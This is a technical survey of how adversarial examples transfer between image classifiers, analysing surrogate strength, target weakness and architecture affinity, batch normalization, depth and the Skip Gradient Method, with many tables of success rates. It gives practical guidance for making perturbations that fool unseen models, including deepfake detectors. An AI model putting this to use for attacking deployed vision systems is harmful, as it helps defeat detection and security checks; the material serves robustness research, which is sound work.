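Visformer was the best surrogate against each of the other three networks with attention, and it fooled the CNNs about as often as they fooled each other. Its examples also transferred better to every CNN than that CNN's examples transferred to it. The same was true of Swin, by about 5 points for ResNet-101 and 10 to 12 points for the other CNNs.

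Eight networks give 56 transfer rates, one for each pairing of a surrogate with a different target, which is enough to fit the three-part split. ResNeXt-50 is the weakest surrogate, at 10 points below average, and Visformer is the strongest, at 11 points above. ViT-B is the hardest target to fool, at 19 points below average, and DenseNet-121 is the easiest, at 13 points above.

The remaining affinities divide the networks into two groups, the CNNs and the four networks with attention. All 24 affinities within a group are positive, averaging 7.3 points, and all 32 between the groups are negative, averaging −5.5 points. The architecture group therefore predicts which pairs transfer better than expected, but its effect, about 13 points, is smaller than the differences between individual surrogates or targets.

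Visformer clearly groups with the transformers in this split. Its average affinity with the CNNs is −4.5 points, close to ViT-B's −5.0. Adversarial examples made on Visformer often fool CNNs because it is a strong surrogate in general, and its convolutional early layers do not seem to give it a special affinity with CNNs.

Swin's rank as a surrogate depends much more on the attack. With input diversity, its average attack success rate over all eight networks, including itself, was 65.7%, second to Visformer's 71.7%. When Liu, Peng and colleagues instead combined gradients from darker copies of the image, Swin's average fell to 45.3%, the lowest of the eight, while ViT-B's rose from 59.3% to 64.4%.

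The large budget is another reason for caution. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that a budget of 16 can lower accuracy by damaging the image, even when two networks share no weakness. Damage that affects all pairs equally would raise the average rate but would not produce the division into two groups.

The split also helps with tables that have only one surrogate. In *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), I-FGSM examples made on a ViT fooled Swin on 33.1% of images, Visformer on 20.6%, PiT on 20.0% and ResNet-101 on 19.8%. PiT is a harder target than most of the CNNs in the full table, so the similar rates for PiT and ResNet-101 could still mean that the ViT's examples transfer to PiT better than its difficulty would predict.

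Target models rank in a similar order of difficulty when the examples come from a CNN. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) reports that examples made on ResNet-34 with the momentum attack fooled VGG-16 47.2% of the time, Swin-T 25.9%, Visformer-S 19.0%, ViT-S 17.4% and ConViT-B 12.3%. ConViT-B was the hardest to fool despite its built-in tendency to act like a CNN. It was also larger than the other three networks with attention, so this is only weak evidence that such a tendency does not help examples from CNNs to transfer.

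### ConvNeXt between CNNs and transformers

ConvNeXt is classed as a CNN but clusters with transformers, so transfer rates from one model to another can help test whether the label or the cluster better predicts transfer. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 with a momentum attack fooled ResNet-152 on 43.0% of images, Inception-v3 on 39.1%, ConvNeXt-T on 27.3%, and Swin-B and ViT-B/16 on about 20% each. The rate for ConvNeXt-T was closer to those for the transformers than to those for the other CNNs, though ConvNeXt-T could be harder to fool in general.

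With ConvNeXt-T as the surrogate and a different attack, the success rates on the other five networks were all between 51% and 58%, so the examples did not work much better on the CNNs than on the transformers. If the CNNs are easier targets, as in most other tests, this would suggest that ConvNeXt has some affinity with the transformers.

Comparing surrogates against the same targets gives stronger evidence. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) includes results for Mixer-B and Swin-B as surrogates with a perturbation budget of 8.

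| Surrogate | Target: DeiT-B | Target: ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B | 52.9% | 26.5% |
| Swin-B | 7.6% | 19.8% |

Mixer-B fooled DeiT-B twice as often as it fooled ConvNeXt-B, while Swin-B did the reverse. If only source strength and target weakness mattered, the same target would be easier for both surrogates to fool. The pattern therefore suggests pair affinity, about 10 points in the two-by-two calculation, and agrees with the clusters. Mixer-B and DeiT-B use 16×16 patches, while Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B use 4×4 patches. Grouping the networks by whether they use attention would predict the opposite pattern, since DeiT and Swin use it and Mixer and ConvNeXt do not.

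The two rows come from different attacks on intermediate features, so the choice of attack could explain part of the reversal. The pairs also share more than patch size, since Swin and ConvNeXt both reduce the resolution in stages while Mixer and DeiT keep it constant. Swin-B's examples fooled VGG-19 on 22.8% of images, slightly more often than they fooled ConvNeXt-B, but VGG-19 was also easy to fool with Mixer-B's examples (43.9%).

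### Architecture and pretraining in deepfake detectors

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained their own detectors instead of relying on published networks, which differ in both architecture and training. These detectors classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated. The study combined six backbones, the networks that extract the features, with two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data, giving 60 detectors.

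Three backbones were CNNs (ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and three were transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). Each was pretrained on either ImageNet or a face-recognition dataset. The detectors were then trained on one of four types of manipulated images or on all four. Mamede and colleagues attacked 2,000 manipulated images with a budget of 8, trying to make them pass as real, and counted only images that the target had recognized as manipulated before the attack.

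They used two attacks, a version of AutoAttack and a C&W-style attack that averages over small random rotations, shifts, scale changes and noise. To estimate each factor's effect, they compared surrogate-target pairs that matched in that factor with pairs that did not, while keeping the other factors the same for the surrogate and the target. The table gives the average increase in the transfer rate, in percentage points.

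| What surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | C&W with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Architecture family (excluding the same backbone) | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |

All eight effects were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The order of the strongest effects stayed the same when Mamede and colleagues left out any one backbone or training set.

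Shared pretraining predicted transfer between two detectors much better than whether both were CNNs or both were transformers. The family effect was still not negligible, because transfer was low overall, averaging only 7.2% with AutoAttack and 19.5% with the other attack.

The exact backbone had a large effect, but this effect includes more than architecture. In 40 of the 90 matched comparisons for the backbone, the detectors with the same backbone also had the same pretraining, so they started from the same weights. Some of their shared weaknesses may come from those weights. The result would be easier to interpret if each backbone had been pretrained several times from different random weights.

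Shared pretraining, however, must also have increased transfer between different backbones, so shared starting weights can't explain its whole effect. The surrogate and target had the same backbone, and so could share starting weights, in only 120 of the 870 comparisons. Even if transfer rose by 100 points in all 120, the overall average would rise by only 13.8 points, well short of the 21.3-point increase found with the C&W-style attack.

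Mamede and colleagues also found no significant asymmetry between CNNs and transformers. With AutoAttack, transfer from transformers to CNNs was 2.3 points lower than the reverse, the opposite of the usual ImageNet pattern, but the difference was not significant after correction. With the C&W-style attack, it was 0.9 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.3 to 9.1. The CNNs and transformers had the same pretraining data, so the result is consistent with differences in training causing part of the asymmetry on ImageNet. But the interval is too wide to exclude a moderate asymmetry, and attacks on a two-class detector may behave differently from attacks on a network with 1,000 classes.

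The sizes of these effects also depend on how much each factor varied. Pretraining on ImageNet and pretraining on face recognition differ much more than two ImageNet recipes do, so pretraining would probably matter less among ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Each combination was trained only once, so the effect of random initial weights is unknown. Within these limits, the study shows that an attacker who knows only the target's architecture family lacks much of the information needed to predict transfer.

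## Changing normalization or depth within one network family

Mamede and colleagues held pretraining and training data fixed by training their own detectors, but swapping backbones still changed many components at once. A more direct test is to change one component of a single design and attack the same targets with both versions. Batch normalization suits this test because many CNNs can train with or without it. Depth is also easy to vary because most families come in several sizes, but deeper networks usually also have more parameters and higher accuracy.

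### What a matched comparison can isolate

Suppose surrogates $A$ and $A'$ differ in one component. In the three-part split, their transfer rates to target $j$ differ by

$$t_{A,j} - t_{A',j} = (u_A - u_{A'}) + (w_{A,j} - w_{A',j})$$

Target weakness is the same for both surrogates, so it cancels out of the difference between them. The target's ordinary mistakes largely cancel too, which helps when a study counts them as transfer. The difference therefore reflects only source strength and pair affinity. If $A$ has the same lead on every target, it is the stronger source. If its lead depends on whether the target has the component, affinity also contributes to it.

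We can do the same calculation for VGG's lead over ResNet, but that lead could come from any of the many differences between the two networks. In a matched pair, where only one component is deliberately changed, the lead must come from that component, from something that changes along with it, or from chance differences between training runs.

The main weakness of this design is that changing one component brings other changes with it. For example, removing batch normalization from ResNet-50 lowers its ImageNet accuracy from 76.5% to 71.6% and slows its training. An attacker choosing between the two versions needs to know only the combined effect, but to draw a conclusion about architecture, researchers would also need to know whether the normalized network would still be the weaker surrogate if both had trained to the same accuracy.

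### VGG-11 with and without batch normalization

*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) uses VGG for most of its experiments because VGG's design developed independently of batch normalization. ResNet and Inception developed alongside batch normalization, so removing it from them might interfere with other design choices.

The transfer test used downloaded ImageNet versions of VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19, each with and without batch normalization. Adversarial examples were made by running 10 steps of I-FGSM on the two VGG-11s, and transfer was tested on 2,048 images. The steps were small enough that no pixel value could change by more than about 3 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is low for a transfer test. The table gives the target models' accuracy on the adversarial examples, so lower numbers mean more transfer.

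| Target | Attack from plain VGG-11 | Attack from normalized VGG-11 | Lead of plain VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, plain | 37.8% | 58.2% | 20.4 |
| VGG-13, normalized | 42.9% | 45.0% | 2.1 |
| VGG-16, plain | 43.8% | 61.6% | 17.8 |
| VGG-16, normalized | 49.6% | 54.1% | 4.5 |
| VGG-19, plain | 47.9% | 64.4% | 16.5 |
| VGG-19, normalized | 53.8% | 58.7% | 4.9 |

Plain VGG-11 was a better surrogate than normalized VGG-11 against all six targets. Plain VGG-16 normally classifies about 72% of ImageNet images correctly. Adversarial examples made on plain VGG-11 lowered that accuracy by about 28 points, and those made on normalized VGG-11 lowered it by about 10. The attack worked on both surrogates, reducing accuracy to 1.2% on plain VGG-11 and 0.3% on the normalized version.

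Plain VGG-11's lead was much smaller on normalized targets, and its 2.1-point lead on VGG-13 could be due to chance with this many images. Averaged over plain and normalized targets, plain VGG-11 led by about 11 points at each depth. The two-by-two calculation also gives pairs that match in normalization an affinity of 3 to 5 points. Removing batch normalization therefore made VGG-11 a stronger source, and adversarial examples also transferred somewhat better between networks that matched in normalization.

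Galloway and colleagues ran this test to rule out gradient masking, in which a network only looks robust because its gradients are of little use for building an attack. Direct PGD attacks had left the normalized VGGs with 8.5 to 11 points less top-5 accuracy than the plain ones (top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses). If gradient masking explained that gap, examples made on plain VGG-11 should have transferred badly, but they transferred better than those made on the normalized version. Galloway and colleagues concluded that plain networks use more stable features.

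Galloway and colleagues acknowledge that the downloaded networks came without training details. They take this as a sign that the result does not depend on particular settings, but the plain and normalized versions may also have been trained differently. To partly address this, they trained an eight-layer VGG on CIFAR-10 with and without normalization, using the same learning rate. The two versions reached nearly the same accuracy (87.9% plain and 88.7% normalized), but under direct PGD the plain version kept 52.9% accuracy and the normalized one 35.7%. Normalization therefore lowered robustness to direct attacks even with matched training, but they did not repeat the transfer test on these networks.

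### More attacks and more targets

That test used only VGGs as targets. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) tested transfer to six ImageNet CNNs from VGG-19 and ResNet-50 surrogates, each with and without batch normalization. It used I-FGSM alone and with three additions: momentum, input diversity, and a translation-invariant method that in effect averages the gradient over shifted copies of the image.

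Their published averages include the surrogate's own network as a target. The table below excludes it and averages the success rates on the other five networks.

| Surrogate | I-FGSM | Momentum | Input diversity | Translation-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, normalized | 41.6% | 55.4% | 56.8% | 52.1% |
| VGG-19, plain | 57.8% | 68.0% | 66.3% | 63.2% |
| ResNet-50, normalized | 69.1% | 79.4% | 89.4% | 72.8% |
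| ResNet-50, plain | 88.7% | 90.9% | 96.4% | 90.1% |

The surrogate without normalization did better in 39 of the 40 combinations of network, attack and target. The exception was ResNet-50 against VGG-19 with input diversity, where both versions succeeded more than 95% of the time. The gains were largest against Inception-v3, where I-FGSM examples from ResNet-50 succeeded 34.2% of the time with normalization and 72.1% without.

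On CIFAR-10, I-FGSM examples made on ResNet-18 succeeded 71.4% of the time with normalization and 89.6% without it, averaged over six targets. For examples made on VGG-16, removing normalization raised the success rate on the five other targets from 72.8% to 87.0%. Without normalization, examples from both surrogates fooled every target except AlexNet at least 98% of the time.

These results are strong evidence of a difference in source strength. DenseNet-121, ResNet-152, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 all use batch normalization, so affinity should have favoured the normalized surrogates. Yet plain VGG-19 led by 12 to 19 points on these four targets with I-FGSM. Galloway and colleagues found a lead of 2 to 5 points on normalized VGGs. A larger perturbation budget could explain the wider lead, but Benz and colleagues do not state the budget for their transfer tests.

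The ResNet comparison is also better controlled than the VGG comparisons, because Benz and colleagues trained both ResNets themselves with the same settings but downloaded the VGGs.

The original VGG's lack of batch normalization could explain part of its lead over normalized ResNets in older studies. Removing batch normalization improves transfer from both VGG-19 and ResNet-50. Without it, ResNet-50 was the better surrogate. With I-FGSM, it averaged 87% on DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, which belong to neither family, while VGG-19 averaged 58%. VGG's lead in the older studies therefore doesn't show that its arrangement of layers is better for transfer than ResNet's.

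When Ravikumar and colleagues trained copies of VGG-11 with SGD, batch normalization raised transfer between the copies instead of lowering it. Both the surrogate and the target had batch normalization, though, and normalized networks are easier to fool directly, so an easier target could have more than offset a weaker surrogate. But in Galloway and colleagues' table, examples transferred better between two VGGs without normalization than between two with it, so normalizing both networks can raise or lower transfer.

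### Does normalization favour fragile features?

To explain their results, Benz and colleagues argue that normalization helps a network learn fragile features. They say that an attack on such a network mainly alters these features, and that other networks are less likely to depend on exactly the same ones. Naseer and colleagues also used the distinction between robust and fragile features to explain VGG's strength.

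To test the part about learning, they trained ResNet-18 on images in which only fragile features could predict the label. They perturbed each image so that another network gave it a randomly chosen label, then used that label for training. A person would see a dog labelled as a truck, for example, because only the perturbation links the image to its new label. ResNet-18 began to learn after about 25 epochs (passes through the training data) with batch normalization, but never did better than guessing without it.

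In another experiment, the robust features of each image indicated one class and the fragile features another. After a few epochs, the normalized network predicted the robust features' class on about 80% of test images. By the end of training, it predicted the fragile features' class more often than the robust features' class. The network without normalization mostly predicted the robust features' class throughout training.

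These experiments directly support the claim that normalization helps this network learn fragile features, but they leave open whether it is needed. The plain ResNet-18 may have failed on the relabelled images because it is harder to train, and a different learning rate or initialization might have let it succeed. Fixup, an initialization method that lets a ResNet train with little or no normalization, would be a good way to test this. If a plain network with Fixup learned the relabelled images as well as a normalized one, easier optimization would be the better explanation.

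If the argument is right, normalization should also matter less in adversarially trained networks, because this training discourages fragile features with or without normalization. Benz and colleagues have some evidence for this from five versions of VGG-16, one without normalization and four with different kinds of it. They altered an image of one class, with no limit on the size of the change, until one version's last hidden layer responded as it did to an image of another class. They then checked how often the other versions gave the altered image the second image's label.

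Against the three versions that can be targets for both networks, images made on the plain network succeeded 73% of the time and images made on the batch-normalized network 55%. When all the networks had adversarial training, the rates were 80% and 82%, so the disadvantage of batch normalization disappeared, as the argument implies. But ordinary attacks limit the size of the change and this one did not, so the result would be more convincing if it also held for adversarial examples with small changes.

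Adversarially trained surrogates can transfer very well under ordinary attacks even when they have batch normalization. With I-FGSM, two adversarially trained ResNet-50s with normalization averaged 97.2% and 94.8% on the five other targets, compared with 88.7% for the plain, normally trained version. Adding input diversity lowered the two averages to 95.4% and 90.7%. *The Scissors Effect* likewise reports that input diversity can hurt transfer from such surrogates.

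The evidence from random noise is mixed. Benz and colleagues found that VGG-16 was more robust to noisy images without normalization, and they assume that noise damages fragile features most. Galloway and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the normalized versions of VGG-16 and VGG-19 scored about 4 to 5 points higher in top-5 accuracy on noisy images than the unnormalized ones. If noise mainly damages fragile features, the ImageNet result counts against the idea that normalized networks depend on them more. It also conflicted with the results of Galloway and colleagues' direct attacks, which was part of their reason for running the transfer test.

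### Accuracy, training time and smoothness

One explanation that does not rely on the distinction between robust and fragile features is that less accurate networks happen to make better surrogates. Benz and colleagues compared several kinds of normalization, and their results are evidence against accuracy as the reason for the difference in direct robustness. Besides batch and layer normalization, they tested instance normalization, which computes its statistics from one channel of one image, and group normalization, which uses groups of channels. The table shows ResNet-50 on ImageNet under a direct PGD attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.25, for pixels between 0 and 1.

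| Normalization | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 28.0% |
| Batch | 76.5% | 19.5% |
| Instance | 68.0% | 13.7% |
| Layer | 71.1% | 17.4% |
| Group | 74.7% | 20.3% |

Layer normalization left clean accuracy almost unchanged but lowered accuracy under attack by more than 10 points. Instance normalization lowered both.

Benz and colleagues did not make the same comparison for ordinary transfer attacks, where they tested only batch normalization. They included all the kinds of normalization in the test that matches hidden-layer responses. In that test, images made on the plain VGG-16 worked best on every target, and those made on the instance-normalized version worked worst. It would be useful to know whether layer normalization also weakens a surrogate under ordinary attacks, since ViT, Swin, MLP-Mixer and ConvNeXt all use it, but its effect in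 a ResNet might not carry over to a transformer.

Training time is harder to rule out. Benz and colleagues saved ResNet-18 at different points in training and used each version as a surrogate. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, transfer rose steeply during the early epochs and then gradually declined. They see this as further support for their argument, because their other experiments suggest that networks learn robust features first. But it also complicates the main comparison, because batch normalization speeds up training, so after the same number of epochs a normalized network may be further past its best point as a surrogate. Comparing the best saved version of each network would show how much of the gap remains.

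Smoothness offers another explanation. Benz and colleagues measured how much the direction of a network's gradient changes when they add a small amount of noise $\nu$ to the image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(x,y),\; \nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)\right)\right]$$

A value near 1 means the gradient keeps almost the same direction nearby. Batch normalization lowered this value throughout normal training, as did the other kinds of normalization. In small ResNets, it was also lower with batch normalization than with Fixup, although the two versions had similar accuracy.

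Benz and colleagues use the measure to indicate how robust a network's features are. A simpler interpretation is that a gradient that changes direction quickly is a poor guide to the loss even a short distance from the image. Wu, Zhu and colleagues had found that these rapid changes reduce transfer and that averaging the gradient over points around the image improves it. Normalized networks could therefore be weak surrogates because the attack follows small irregularities in their loss, whatever features they use.

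Results with FGSM partly support this view. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4, direct FGSM attacks left the plain VGG-16 with 23.3% accuracy and the normalized one with 51.3%, although the normalized network was easier to fool with PGD. FGSM takes a single long step, which works badly when the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the rest of the path.

The transfer results also fit this explanation. On VGG-19, the plain version's lead over the normalized one shrank from 16 points with I-FGSM to about 10 with input diversity, which computes the gradient on randomly resized copies. The transfer rates are far from 100%, so the smaller lead is not just a ceiling effect. Part of the disadvantage of normalized surrogates therefore seems to come from how the attack uses their gradients. If averaging over many noisy copies removed the whole gap, fragile features would explain little of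 it.

Larger gradients alone cannot explain the gap. Galloway and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that gradients grow exponentially with depth in networks with many batch-normalized layers. Larger gradients could make a network easier to fool directly, but doubling the surrogate's whole gradient does not change an attack step that uses only the gradient's sign. Normalization therefore has to change the gradient's direction to affect transfer from the surrogate.

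### Depth on the target's side

Comparisons of depth are less controlled than comparisons of normalization, because published versions of a network with different depths also differ in size and accuracy. Depth could affect how well a surrogate's adversarial examples transfer, how vulnerable a target is to them, or how well they transfer between networks of similar depth.

Galloway and colleagues tested examples from the same two surrogates on VGGs of three depths, so their table shows the effect of the target's depth. Examples made on plain VGG-11 lowered the top-5 accuracy of plain VGG-13 by about 13 points, VGG-16 by 10 and VGG-19 by 9, relative to each network's accuracy on the full test set. The drop also shrank with depth in the other three combinations of plain and normalized networks. Clean accuracy differed by less than 2 points, which cannot account directly for the pattern. A deeper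 VGG could still classify the same images by larger margins.

The deeper targets were also slightly harder to fool directly, with top-5 accuracy under PGD rising from 29.2% for plain VGG-13 to 34.2% for VGG-19. This suggests that they are harder targets in general, although their growing difference in depth from VGG-11 could also reduce affinity. A VGG-19 surrogate would help to separate the two effects. If it fooled VGG-13 more often than it fooled VGG-19, similarity in depth would be an unlikely explanation.

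Transformers show a similar trend. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* reports that FGSM and Square Attack examples transferred less within a family as the models grew larger, and attributes this to the larger number of attention blocks. All the models classified the 1,000 test images correctly before the attack, so the results don't include errors they would have made without it.

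However, the models also differed in size and accuracy. The three ViTs had 8, 12 and 24 layers and 49, 87 and 304 million parameters, and their ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.9% to 83.1%. The smallest and middle models had token vectors of the same size, but the MLP in each layer was about 30% larger in the middle model. The largest ViT also had wider tokens. In T2T-ViT, a transformer that builds its tokens gradually from overlapping patches, the 24-layer version had nearly three times as many parameters as the 14-layer one. Pre-training is a smaller concern because all three ViTs used the same larger collection of images.

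Depth is therefore only one of several possible causes, and its effect may be small with strong attacks. In tests by Mahmood and colleagues, examples transferred about 90% of the time between a 12-layer and a 24-layer ViT with the same image size. To isolate depth, researchers would have to make the deeper network narrower, so that both have the same number of parameters, and train both to similar accuracy.

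### ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 as surrogates

The clearest comparison of surrogate depth comes from a table of transfer rates in Liu, Ye and colleagues' work on early features. They attacked ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 with a budget of 16, using six methods that all add momentum and average the gradient over 21 transformed copies of the image at each step. They note that with their own attack, ResNet-18 was the better surrogate on 7 of the 10 shared targets. The table below gives ResNet-18's lead in percentage points for all six attacks. Negative numbers mean that ResNet-101 did better.

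| Target | Average lead of ResNet-18 | Range over six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 6.5 | 3.8 to 9.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 6.1 | 1.1 to 11.3 |
| Inception-v4 | 5.4 | 1.8 to 10.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | −4.5 to 3.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | −0.9 | −4.4 to 2.6 |
| Swin | −2.1 | −8.8 to 3.5 |
| Visformer | −4.9 | −11.8 to 2.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | −9.6 | −24.9 to −2.4 |
| CaiT (a deep transformer) | −9.8 | −24.2 to −1.8 |
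| PiT | −13.6 | −21.8 to −5.2 |

Under every attack, ResNet-18 was a better source of adversarial examples than ResNet-101 against DenseNet-121 and both Inception networks, while ResNet-101 was better against ViT, PiT and CaiT. For the other four targets, which source was better depended on the attack, and some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The reversal means that the two ResNets also differ in affinity, with ResNet-101 closer to the transformers and ResNet-18 closer to the older CNNs. If depth only made a surrogate stronger or weaker in general, the same network would lead on every target. Likewise, accuracy could explain the reversal only if more accurate surrogates transferred better to some targets and worse to others. That is possible, because ResNet-101 is more accurate than ResNet-18 and the transformers here are generally more accurate than the older CNNs.

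The size of ResNet-101's lead depends heavily on the attack. Against ViT, one method that uses copies of the image at several scales and positions succeeded 46.4% of the time with examples made on ResNet-18 and 71.3% with examples made on ResNet-101. For another method, the rates were 62.2% and 64.6%. With the simpler combination of momentum and input diversity, Liu, Peng and colleagues found almost no difference between the two ResNets against ViT-B. ResNet-18 led by almost 9 points against Swin, and ResNet-101 led by only 3.5 points against PiT.

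ResNet-18 did unusually well with Liu, Ye and colleagues' own attack. Of the six attacks, this was the only one where ResNet-18 led on Visformer, and it also gave ResNet-18 its largest lead on Swin. Some of this advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers chose the attack's settings using ResNet-18 as the surrogate.

Liu, Ye and colleagues suggest that a surrogate's value depends on its capacity and on whether its early layers respond differently to the transformed copies. They did not test whether this explains the difference between the two ResNets. The networks also differ in more than depth. Each residual module in ResNet-18 has two 3×3 convolutions, while each module in ResNet-101 has one 3×3 convolution between two 1×1 convolutions, and ResNet-101 produces four times as many channels at the end of each stage. Comparing ResNet-101 with ResNet-50 or ResNet-152 would avoid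 this problem because all three use the same kind of module.

*Latent Transfer Attack* makes one such comparison, in which ResNet-152 did slightly better than ResNet-50. Researchers have also varied depth in tests of the Skip Gradient Method and in attacks on commercial services. The most consistent result so far is that adversarial examples from ResNet-18 transfer better than those from ResNet-101 to older CNNs outside the ResNet family, but this may depend as much on the type of residual module as on depth.

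## Skip connections and the path of the gradient

The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) of Wu and colleagues changes only the backward pass, which carries the gradient from the loss back to the pixels, so any change in transfer must come from how the attack routes the gradient through the same trained surrogate. SGM therefore cannot be used to test whether training a network with skip connections makes it a better surrogate. VGG has no skip connections and is still a strong surrogate under many attacks.

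### How the gradient splits into paths

A residual block adds the output of its module $f$ to its own input, so the derivative of the block is 1 plus the derivative of the module. For three blocks in a row, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_3}\left(1+\frac{\partial f_3}{\partial z_2}\right)\left(1+\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial z_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial z_0}\right)$$

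Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, one for each path the gradient can take. At every block, a path goes either through the module or around it. ResNet-18 has eight blocks, so it has 256 such paths.

SGM multiplies each module's derivative by a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For $N$ blocks, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_N}\prod_{i=0}^{N-1}\left(1+\gamma\frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i}\right)\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}$$

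A path through $k$ modules now has weight $\gamma^k$, so the path that uses only skip connections keeps its full weight. The change needs almost no extra computation and works with any gradient-based attack.

For example, suppose $z_0$ is a single pixel, the three modules have derivatives of 1, 1 and −1.5, and the gradient arriving from the loss is 1. (In a real network, these derivatives are large matrices.) The table shows what the paths contribute with and without a decay of $\gamma = 0.5$.

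| Modules on the path | Number of paths | Ordinary contribution | Weight | Contribution with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.125 | −0.19 |
| All paths | 8 | −2 | | 0.56 |

The ordinary gradient is negative and the SGM gradient is positive, so an attack that follows the sign would move the pixel in the opposite direction under SGM. Shrinking all eight paths equally would not have changed the sign.

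Wu and colleagues describe the decay as stronger in early layers, since the gradient reaching them has already passed through later modules. However, the formula multiplies each module's derivative by $\gamma$ once, so the weight a path loses depends on how many modules it crosses, regardless of their position.

### Results on ResNets and DenseNets

The idea came from a small experiment on ResNet-18. Wu and colleagues ran I-FGSM with a perturbation budget of 16 on 5,000 ImageNet images, blocked different gradient routes through the last three residual modules, and tested the examples on VGG-19. Bypassing the last two modules raised the success rate from 52.52% to 62.10%. Forcing the gradient through all three modules, with no skip connections, gave the lowest success rate. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024), a longer version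 of the work, adds that sending the whole gradient through the skip connections also lowers success, because too little information about the input remains.

The main test used eight surrogates against Inception-v3, with 10 steps of PGD, a perturbation budget of 16 and $\gamma = 0.5$. All eight surrogates classified the 5,000 images correctly before the attack. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

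| Surrogate | Residual modules | PGD | PGD with SGM | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 23.2% | 28.9% | 5.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 16 | 24.4% | 43.4% | 19.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 22.8% | 36.7% | 13.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 23.0% | 38.4% | 15.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 26.6% | 44.8% | 18.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | – | 30.7% | 57.4% | 26.7 |
| DenseNet-169 | – | 30.9% | 60.5% | 29.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | – | 36.0% | 65.5% | 29.5 |

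Inception-v3's ordinary mistakes affect both sets of rates, so they cannot explain the gains.

A stronger decay worked better for ResNets. With $\gamma = 0.2$, examples from ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3 on 57.2% of images, compared with 50.2% for momentum and 54.0% for input diversity. Adding SGM to the combination of momentum and input diversity raised the success rate of DenseNet-201 examples against Inception-v3 from 76.7% to 85.7%.

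With $\gamma = 0.2$, SGM improved transfer from ResNet-152 to six other networks by 26 to 35 points. The average gain was 31 points on the three targets without skip connections (VGG-19, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4) and 30 points on the three with them (DenseNet-201, SENet-154 and Inception-ResNet-v2). SGM therefore seems to make ResNet-152 a stronger source in general, rather than specifically for targets with skip connections.

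Wu and colleagues also found that the best value of $\gamma$ depended mainly on the surrogate, so an attacker can tune it on another known network instead of the target.

### Do more skip connections mean more transfer?

Wu and colleagues' results give only limited support to their conclusion that adversarial examples become more transferable as a network gains skip connections, especially with SGM. Under plain PGD, examples made on ResNet-18, 34, 50 and 101 all had success rates between 22.8% and 24.4%, although ResNet-101 has about four times as many skip connections as ResNet-18. Only ResNet-152 had a somewhat higher rate.

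With SGM the differences are larger, but they do not follow the number of skip connections. ResNet-34 has about a third as many skip connections as ResNet-152 and did nearly as well. It did better than ResNet-101, which has about twice as many. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 have the same number, yet their rates differ by almost 7 points. ResNet-34 uses a simpler two-convolution module, so Wu and colleagues compare only ResNets with the same type of module. Among ResNet-50, 101 and 152, transfer rises with depth, but these networks also differ in parameters and accuracy, and a deeper network has more long paths for SGM to suppress.

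The DenseNets were the best surrogates in this test. DenseNet-201 transferred better than ResNet-152 under one-step attacks, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its having about 30 times as many skip connections. But DenseNet-201 also concatenates features instead of adding them and has a different overall design, so the number of skip connections may not be the cause.

The ranking also depends on the target. Against VGG-19, the ordinary attacks were much less successful with ResNet-152 as the surrogate than with ResNet-18. Wu and colleagues suspect that adversarial examples from shallow networks transfer better to other shallow networks. The later finding that ResNet-18 is a better surrogate than ResNet-101 against older CNNs is consistent with this.

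Which surrogate was better against three adversarially trained Inception-type networks depended on the attack. With SGM alone, DenseNet-201 fooled one of them on 41.5% of images and ResNet-152 on 31.6%. Adding the translation-invariant method reversed the order, with 46.1% for DenseNet-201 and 52.6% for ResNet-152. A rule that more skip connections give more transfer would not predict this reversal.

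### Transformers and networks without skip connections

In transformers, Wang, Mo and colleagues apply $\gamma$ to both the attention and the MLP in each block, so a path through both has weight $\gamma^2$. The same rule works for MLP-Mixer.

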